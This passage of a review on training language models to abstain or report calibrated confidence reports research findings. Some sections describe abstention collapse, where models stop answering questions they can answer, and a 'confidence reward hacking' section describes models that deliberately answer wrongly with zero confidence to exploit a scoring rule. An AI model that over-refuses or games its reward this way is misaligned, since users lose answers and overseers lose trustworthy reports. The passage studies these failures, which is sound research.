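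A model can also learn to say "I don't know" too broadly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using factual questions, then tested it on school maths problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, whereas the original model solved 83.0%. Another weakness is that researchers choose the labels before training starts, but training changes which questions the model can answer.

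### Right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention

Developers commonly train models to reason by giving them 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this reward affects abstention. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unsolvable word problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, abstained on 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. The other three abstained on 1% or fewer.

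The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on solvable school problems and stayed at 72% on a harder set. The smallest model abstained on just 4% of the unanswerable problems, and did not abstain reliably until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. When half of the problems were unanswerable, another model's average accuracy on solvable maths fell from about 55% to 45%.

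This reward combines two reasons for abstaining. Suppose an assistant thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability $u$, and would solve it with probability $p$ if it is sound. Abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so abstaining pays when

$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

If the assistant is 90% sure of its solution, it should abstain only if it thinks the problem is at least 47% likely to be flawed. If it has a 5% chance of solving the problem, it should abstain even if it thinks the problem is only 5% likely to be flawed. The assistant therefore has a reason to call hard problems unanswerable, even though abstaining on a sound problem earns nothing.

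### Comparing responses within a group

Most later experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The assistant writes several responses to the same question, and the training program gives each response a reward $r_i$. It then calculates the response's advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

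Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point.

Suppose the ternary reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of four responses with three wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The abstention's reward is 0.75 above the average, so its advantage is 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and the assistant will abstain more often on such questions. If the other three responses are correct, the abstention's advantage is −1.73. The table compares these advantages with those under a right-or-wrong reward, which gives −1 to both abstentions and errors.

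| Other responses in the group | Abstention's advantage, ternary reward | Abstention's advantage, right-or-wrong reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three wrong | +1.73 | 0 |
| One correct, two wrong | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Two correct, one wrong | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| Three correct | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With a right-or-wrong reward, abstaining never scores above the group average, which explains why the assistant stops doing it. The ternary reward favours abstaining when most of the assistant's attempts at a question fail, so those attempts serve as a test of whether it knows the answer.

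The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups with all three kinds of response. In the first and last rows, the group contains only two different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the distance between them, so an abstention reward of −0.9 or +0.9 would give the same advantage of ±1.73. In the second row, which has all three kinds, raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the abstention's advantage from −0.15 to 0.70.

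### A ternary reward on factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained models with this ternary reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked the answers against the key. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B with access to the web pages answered 48.8% of the test questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised correct answers to 60.3%, but 39.5% were still wrong and the model almost never abstained. Training with the ternary reward led to 56.6% correct answers, 19.4% wrong answers and 24.0% abstentions.

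An RLHF baseline in the same experiment gave 52.7% correct answers and 39.7% wrong ones, so it removed few errors. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while models trained only for accuracy gave wrong answers nearly every time.

Larger models make fewer errors to begin with and gain less from the ternary reward. The reward lowered the share of wrong answers from 27.1% to 18.2% for a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 26.4% to 17.3% for one with 70 billion. The larger model's share of correct answers fell only slightly, from 58.5% to 57.9%.

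### Varying the abstention reward

A higher reward for abstaining raises the confidence threshold for answering, so it should lead to more abstentions. Wei and colleagues tried three reward values. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tried a range of values on two smaller models in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), using medical entrance exam questions with four choices plus "I don't know". In all of these runs, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1.

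| Model and test | Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with web pages | −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| | 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| | 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, medical exams | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
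| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B, medical exams | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All three models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. At a reward of −0.5, neither model abstained on the medical questions. The theory predicts this, because with four choices a 25% threshold never makes abstaining better than guessing.

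The table also allows a rough test of whether the models abstained on the right questions. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, abstentions rose by 9.7 points and correct answers fell by 6.1. This means the models would have answered about 63% of the newly abandoned questions correctly. That fits the theory well, since raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should remove answers whose chance of being right lies between those values. The earlier step, from −0.5 to 0, fits less well, because only about 13% of the abandoned answers would have been right and the theory predicts 25% to 50%.

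Wei and colleagues recommend an abstention reward of 0 because it gave the highest truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours training with that same reward. If each abstention counts as half a point instead, the run trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 out of 100, compared with 49.2 for the run trained with a reward of 0.

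The medical results are less precise because Jha and colleagues tested each model on only about 100 questions. In other runs, the abstention reward did not reliably control how often the model abstained. When the researchers used R-Tuning to teach Granite to abstain on the medical questions before training it with the reward, it abstained 4% to 8% of the time whatever the reward, from −0.5 to 0.1. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes gives. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite never abstained on these problems.

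Jha and colleagues also tried teaching abstention on the maths problems by labelling a random 30% of examples "I don't know" before the reinforcement learning. The resulting model got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They compare this with the untrained model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong, but the version trained by reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong. The abstaining model had 31 points fewer correct answers than that version and only 8 points fewer wrong ones, so most of its abstentions were on problems it could have solved.

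### How abstention takes over

Granite's 100% abstention is an example of collapse, the main failure in these experiments. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced how collapse begins. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the ternary reward on factual questions from Natural Questions, without giving it any documents. Early in training, among the groups of responses that could change how often the model abstained, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in these groups, however small the abstention reward, so the model began to abstain more often, including on questions it could have learned to answer. In one set of runs it soon abstained on every question. All the responses in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning.

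Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point doesn't prevent this. Let $a$ be the probability that the assistant answers a question and $v$ the log odds of answering. In their simplest model, where each question has its own $v$, training changes it at the rate

$$a(1-a)\left[m - \beta(v - v_0)\right].$$

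Here $m$ is the expected score from answering minus the score from abstaining, $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the assistant answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Any pull back toward answering is therefore very weak once the assistant has almost stopped answering.

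If each question had its own $v$, this would do little harm, because $v$ would rise on questions worth answering and fall on the others. But an assistant uses the same weights for every question. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of being right, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and an abstention earns 0. Answering an easy question then earns 0.8 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 2.6. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which earns an average of 0.4 points per question. But an assistant that answers everything loses an average of 0.9 points per question, so a change that makes it less willing to answer questions of both kinds will raise its score at first. As its average reward climbs from −0.9 towards 0, the training curve looks like steady improvement.

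Che and colleagues confirmed the effect on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had made it stop answering without removing the knowledge. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

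A single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, collapsed just as fast and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps before recovering. The researchers designed the mixture to cause collapse and made the model's first word determine whether it answered or refused. The experiment shows that collapse can make a model refuse questions it can answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

GRPO can also change the threshold. In a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, the threshold is therefore 50%. A developer who chose a penalty of 9 to get a 90% threshold would then be training the assistant to answer some questions on which it is only 60% sure.

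### Predicting a collapse

These results suggest that developers can check before training whether the assistant's average accuracy when it answers is below the confidence threshold. If it is, answering everything scores worse than abstaining on everything, and collapse is possible.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this on school maths problems with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so they predicted that it would stop answering if the penalty for an error exceeded 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3 points. With a penalty of about 9, it stopped answering nearly all the problems in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, slightly above the predicted limit, it kept answering in the single run at that setting. They suggest that training can improve an assistant's accuracy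 fast enough that answering remains worthwhile. In related experiments on logic puzzles, models kept answering below the predicted limit only when the reward depended on whether their attempts were valid.

The check also explains why the two models in the medical experiment behaved differently. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered, just below the 50% threshold and far below the 65% one. After training, it abstained on 78% of questions at the 50% threshold and on all of them at the 65% threshold. Qwen3 4B started at 71%, above every threshold that Jha and colleagues tried, and never collapsed.

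But accuracy below the threshold doesn't always lead to collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided it because the penalty for an error was only as large as the reward for a correct answer, and because its training questions may have been easy enough to make answering worthwhile. The run with an abstention reward of 0.5 is harder to explain this way. Its threshold was 75%, and before training the model was right on only 53% of the test questions it answered, yet after training it abstained on just a third of the questions.

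### Three repairs and their costs

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, bases rewards on whether any response in a group is correct. If so, correct answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If not, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. Training has two stages to prevent an early collapse. In the first, half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, which gives abstentions no advantage over errors in groups without a correct answer. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward.

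The first stage needs this mixture. When the researchers used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage couldn't bring it back. Leaving out the right-or-wrong reward lowered correct answers from 42.7% to 36.0%.

With the full method, Llama 3.1 8B gave 42.7% correct answers on Natural Questions, compared with 34.9% under the ordinary ternary reward, but wrong answers rose from 11.5% to 16.7%. The new reward partly just lowers the threshold. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer and each is right with probability $p$. Abstaining earns 1 if all seven are wrong and −1 otherwise, or $2(1-p)^7 - 1$ on average. Answering earns $2p - 1$. Abstaining therefore pays only when $(1-p)^7 > p$, which is true when $p$ is below about 20%. (This ignores the division by the standard deviation.)

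Whether KARL is better therefore depends on the cost of an error. If an error costs 1 point, it beats the ternary reward by 26.0 points to 23.4 per 100 questions. If an error costs 3, it scores −7.4 and the ternary reward scores 0.4. Gao and colleagues use a different measure, which simplifies to

$$\text{correct} + \text{abstained} \times (1 - \text{abstained}).$$

On this measure, replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises the score only until the assistant abstains on half the questions, and lowers it after that. A cautious assistant therefore scores badly on a hard test even if all its abstentions are justified.

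Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The assistant answers every question and reports its confidence, and it is rewarded for both correct answers and accurate confidence. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. With the 1.5B model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of known questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%. In a single run, the 7B model answered 98% of known questions.

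Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the ternary reward but then add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the abstention's advantage, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. The abstention gains 0.5 if a quarter of the attempts succeed and loses 0.5 if three quarters do. The researchers first tried adding this term to the reward itself, but that changed the group's average and weakened the signal from rare correct answers, lowering accuracy by 0.76 points.

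The final version was almost as accurate as the ordinary ternary reward (72.6% compared with 72.7%), but its benefit was small. It scored higher on abstention in 17 of 31 datasets, and a result at least this favourable would occur about 36% of the time if the two methods were equally good. TIAR also strengthens the push towards abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for collapse. In a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, it raises the abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73. The researchers trained for only 20 steps on 656 questions, so a slow collapse might not have had time to appear.

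### Fewer wrong answers or more knowledge

An assistant can make fewer errors by learning to answer more questions correctly or by declining to answer the ones it would get wrong. The table separates the two effects. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Test and model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
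| CRAG with web pages, Llama 3.1 8B (Wei and colleagues) | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| | Ternary | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| CRAG without web pages, Llama 3.1 8B (Wei and colleagues) | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| | R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 40% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 43% |
| | Ternary | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |
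| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B (Gao and colleagues) | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| | Ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |
| Medical exams, Qwen3 4B (Jha and colleagues) | None | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 71% |
| | Ternary, abstention reward 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |
| Medical exams, Granite 3.3 2B (Jha and colleagues) | None | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 48% |
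| | Ternary, abstention reward 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | — |

The ternary reward increased the number of correct answers only when the model could read web pages, and even then the right-or-wrong reward increased it more. The gain probably came from learning to use the pages. Without web pages, the model gave slightly fewer correct answers than before training and far fewer wrong ones. Rewarding abstention therefore made the assistant more reliable mainly by making it more selective about which questions it answered.

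The right-or-wrong reward raised correct answers on Natural Questions from 38.7% to 56.3% when the model had no documents to consult. At most 6 points of this gain can come from answering questions on which the model used to abstain. Correct answers also rose from 55.8% to 66.0% on biomedical questions, which weren't part of the training. The model had probably learned to make better use of facts it already contained, which makes the untrained model an easy baseline to beat. KARL beat it by 4 points on Natural Questions but gave 13.6 points fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward.

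If the two versions of the model had the same knowledge, comparing the ternary and right-or-wrong rows gives a rough estimate of over-abstention. On CRAG with web pages, abstentions rose by 23.8 points and correct answers fell by 3.7, so the model would have been right on about 16% of the extra questions it declined to answer. On Natural Questions, the figure was 40% with the ternary reward and 33% with KARL. These averages are below the 50% threshold, but the declined questions could still include many that the model could have answered with near certainty.

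### New topics, unanswerable questions and long answers

Training on one kind of question changes how an assistant treats others. Wei and colleagues trained a model on CRAG and tested it on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Without documents, its wrong answers fell from 64.7% to 16.0%, while its correct answers fell only from 10.5% to 8.2%. On school maths problems, it abstained on just 2.7% and solved slightly more than before, so it hadn't learned to abstain on everything unfamiliar.

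Gao and colleagues had less success with the same ternary reward. After training on Natural Questions, their Llama model abstained on 28.1% of a set of difficult reasoning tasks, up from 2.1%. Its correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4% on those tasks and from 55.8% to 39.0% on biomedical questions. KARL mostly avoided these losses, with 62.5% correct on the reasoning tasks and 57.7% on the biomedical questions.

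Questions with no answer test whether the assistant can notice a problem with the question rather than a gap in its own knowledge. Pan and colleagues trained their models only on questions with answers, then tested them on a benchmark of questions without answers. On questions with a false premise, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on just 46.7% with either the ternary reward or TIAR, while Qwen3 8B abstained on 87.7% with the ternary reward and 89.5% with TIAR.

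Shi and colleagues trained directly on unanswerable maths questions, and the effect carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, rose from 9% to 99%. However, they tested answerable questions only in maths. An assistant that said "I don't know" to every factual question would also have done well, so the result doesn't show that the model could tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones.

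None of these experiments trained assistants to write long answers. A biography might contain nine correct facts and a wrong birthday, and the best response would leave out the birthday or mark it as uncertain. A ternary reward can only score the whole biography as correct, wrong or an abstention. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is too coarse for such answers and suggest that future work use finer scores. Pan and colleagues note a similar problem in conversation, where an assistant may do better to ask a clarifying question or give a partial answer.

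### Dependence on answer keys and graders

Grading mistakes can also teach an assistant to abstain too much. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of the CRAG questions and got none right, probably because a fixed rule rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If an assistant is right 80% of the time but the grader recognizes only half of its correct answers, the assistant appears to be right 40% of the time. If the scoring favors answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, the assistant gets more reward by abstaining.

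A grader that is too lenient gives the assistant less reason to abstain, because the assistant gets credit for some wrong answers. Graders can also misjudge hedged answers, so Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check.

Errors in grading also make small improvements hard to confirm. Pan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the grader in both training and testing. In an earlier evaluation, it agreed with human judgments 82.3% of the time. Most of the differences between TIAR and the ordinary ternary reward were a point or two. The larger gains in TruthRL are better supported, since three graders gave the trained model truthfulness scores between 35.6 and 39.7, compared with 1.9 to 6.5 for the untrained one.

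## Training experiments: rewarding the assistant for accurate stated confidence

Training with an abstention reward fixes in advance how confident the assistant must be to answer, and when it says "I don't know", the user doesn't learn its best guess. Che and colleagues propose rewarding both the answer and the stated confidence, which avoids both problems. The assistant can reply "September 10, 20% sure", and the user can decide whether that is good enough.

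### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The assistant reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

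The squared term is the Brier penalty, so the assistant does best by stating its true chance of being right, $p$. Its expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

The average reward increases with $p$, so an honest assistant still gains by being right more often. Its reward averages 0.25 when it is 50% sure and 0.64 when it is 80% sure. When Damani and colleagues used the Brier penalty alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

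Other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier penalty if they meet one condition. Let $\lambda$ be the reward for a correct answer, and let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties for stating confidence $p$ in a right and a wrong answer. The theorem requires

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

In other words, a right answer must score at least as well as a wrong one at every stated confidence. For the Brier penalty, the left-hand side is $1-2p$, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln((1-p)/p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough. With a reward of 1 and a logarithmic penalty, an assistant that is less than about 65% sure scores higher on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

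Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Giving the Brier penalty too much weight also allows it. Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward to $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever the assistant is less than 50% sure. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary datasets sometimes exploited such rewards on selected questions, while rewards that met the paper's conditions were resistant.

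Damani and colleagues produced the effect only in an artificial task. Their model saw up to five random draws from five options and was asked to predict the next one, but could reply "−1" with zero confidence if it was very unsure. With the logarithmic score, it gave that reply nearly every time and got nothing right, while with the Brier penalty it was right 34.4% of the time.

### Results inside and outside the training domain

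Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack facts it needed. They trained a separate copy of the model on 15,000 maths problems. They tested each model on the kind of question it was trained on and on several unrelated datasets.

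| Training data | Reward | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

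RLCR greatly reduced calibration error in the training domain with almost no loss of accuracy. It also roughly halved the error in other domains, but left a large gap of 21 to 25 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A user who sets a 75% confidence threshold for questions outside the training domain could get answers that are right much less often than that.

RLCR also made the model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training on HotpotQA, the AUC was 0.69 in the same domain and 0.68 in other domains, compared with 0.50 in both for the right-or-wrong reward. This is a clearer improvement than Leng and colleagues achieved with their repaired reward models. A separate 7B model trained to predict which answers were right had a higher AUC than RLCR on maths (0.78 against 0.67) but a lower one in other domains (0.55 against 0.60).

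The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was asked to write an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### A logarithmic score and confident errors

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic score with no separate reward for correctness. If the model states confidence $q$, the penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The model writes its answer first and training changes only the stated confidence, so the model can't improve its score by answering wrong on purpose.

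The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would have an infinite penalty, so the researchers treat 10 as 99.9% and 0 as 0.1%. The table compares the penalties for a wrong answer.

| Stated confidence | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100%, treated as 99.9% in the logarithmic score | 1.00 | 6.91 |

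When an answer is wrong, raising the stated confidence from 90% to 100% increases the Brier penalty by less than a quarter but triples the logarithmic penalty. On the 0-to-10 scale, an assistant choosing between 9 and 10 should pick 10 only if it is more than 95% sure under the Brier penalty, or about 98% sure under the logarithmic one. The logarithmic score therefore gives a stronger reason to avoid false certainty, which matters for questions such as drug doses. It also makes training more sensitive to grading mistakes, because a correct answer that the grader wrongly rejects can lose 6.91 points.

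Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The results were mixed on questions unlike those in training. Calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but hardly changed on common-sense questions (0.28 before and 0.29 after). The AUC rose on both, but only to between 0.64 and 0.66.

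These results can't be compared directly with RLCR's because the models, datasets and training methods differ. But Damani and colleagues compared the two scores within RLCR on HotpotQA. The logarithmic version had slightly lower accuracy (59.5% against 62.1%) and a higher calibration error (0.07 against 0.03), with no sign of deliberate errors. In other domains, both versions had a calibration error of 0.21.

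### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Researchers at OpenAI had proposed telling the assistant the threshold and letting it decide whether to answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3 4B on maths problems. Each training prompt contained a random risk level $t$. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and an error lost $t/(1-t)$. The attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often at every risk level. It abstained too often even at $t = 0$, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

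Wu and colleagues then rescaled the rewards to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and $2t-1$ for an abstention, which leaves the threshold at $t$. They also stopped putting $t$ in the prompt. The model stated its confidence once, and its reward was its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. On this scale, that average equals the RLCR reward.

This version worked much better. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions used to test whether the skill transfers. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.

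| Test | Model | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3 4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| | Qwen3 4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| | Qwen3 4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| | GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3 4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| | Qwen3 4B, confidence reward | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
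| | GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

On maths, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 solved many more problems. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects, because the maths-trained model also improved on SimpleQA. But it still abstained poorly there. With a 50% threshold, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, while abstaining every time would have been correct on 94%.

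*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the stated threshold's failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Most groups of responses contained only one or two different rewards, so the division removed the differences in penalty size that distinguish one threshold from another. Without the division, a few errors at a 99% threshold can dominate training, because the penalty for each is 99 points.

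He and colleagues removed the division and multiplied all the rewards at threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$, raising $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. This keeps the same threshold but shrinks the largest penalties. At $t = 0.9$, the penalty for an error falls from 9 points at the start of training to 0.9 at the end. With a threshold of 10% in the prompt, their version of Qwen3 4B abstained on 19% of questions and got 68% of its answers right. With a threshold of 90%, it abstained on 49% and got 81% right, which is still below the threshold.

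They also compared their method with RLCR, using a program to withhold RLCR's answers when the stated confidence was below each threshold. At threshold $t$, a correct answer scored $1-t$, an error $-t$ and an abstention 0. They averaged the scores over ten thresholds and eight datasets, counting every question equally. RLCR did better with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) and worse with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.236 against 0.261). On a checked version of SimpleQA, the larger model scored −0.31 with RLCR and −0.13 with their method, both below the 0 it would have scored by never answering.

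A separate program that judges the assistant's answers can have the same weakness. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained one on Qwen3 14B's answers to TriviaQA questions and compared it with a filter based on the original model's confidence. With the trained program, the assistant answered more questions than with the filter (30.9% vs. 20.2%), and a smaller share of its answers were wrong (14.5% vs. 23.0%). On questions from another dataset, NQ-Open, the program also beat the filter but still scored below an assistant that always abstains.

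### A few favourite numbers

Some models trained this way state only a few round numbers. The RLCR model in a study by He and colleagues only ever gave confidences with one decimal place, such as 0.7 or 0.8, so a user who raised the confidence threshold from 72% to 78% would see no difference.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR on maths problems. The model's calibration error fell, but its stated confidence stayed clustered on a few values that didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model already used these values most often before training and rarely produced others, so the reward could do little to reinforce better ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found similar clusters on programming tasks and proposed reading the confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of having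 it write a number.

Damani and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence varied widely on HotpotQA and that higher confidence went with higher accuracy. This may be because a missing paragraph is a more obvious reason for doubt than a mistake in a long calculation.

Papers also disagree about whether one reward can train both reasoning and stated confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that existing combined rewards noticeably reduce performance, and proposes a separate reward for each. In Damani and colleagues' main experiments, though, performance fell by less than one percentage point in the training domain. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the stated confidence number but scores it using the model's answers to a set of questions, so the reward depends on how confidence compares across them.

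### Confidence in words

People usually express doubt in words, and a long answer may be reliable in one sentence and doubtful in the next. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) therefore calls a text linguistically calibrated for a reader if it lets them make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, someone who reads in a biography that its subject was "probably born in September" might give September a probability of 70%. The assistant's wording suits that reader if their 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time.

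Developers can train the assistant by scoring the reader's forecast with a proper scoring rule. If confident prose persuades the reader that a wrong date is right, the bad forecast lowers the assistant's reward, whereas a preference rating would raise it. But if one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, the same text can't be calibrated for both.

LACIE, a related method from 2024, trains a speaker model based on how a listener model interprets its confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUC of 0.72 for LACIE on TriviaQA, compared with 0.02 and 0.86 for their own method. The LACIE figures come from its original study, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

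Newer methods attach numerical confidence levels to parts of a long answer. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that gives each sentence a confidence level and scores it with a logarithmic rule, based on whether a judge finds the sentence correct. An assistant writing a biography could then express less confidence in the birthday than in the rest.

Wu and colleagues trained a model's confidence in each step of its maths solutions, using only whether the final answer was right. If the confidences are multiplied, ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution. That looks well calibrated when the solution is wrong, even though 80% may be far too high for the faulty step. Using the lowest confidence instead rewards the model for identifying its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the AUC for individual steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79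 with the minimum.

### Comparison with a plain abstention reward

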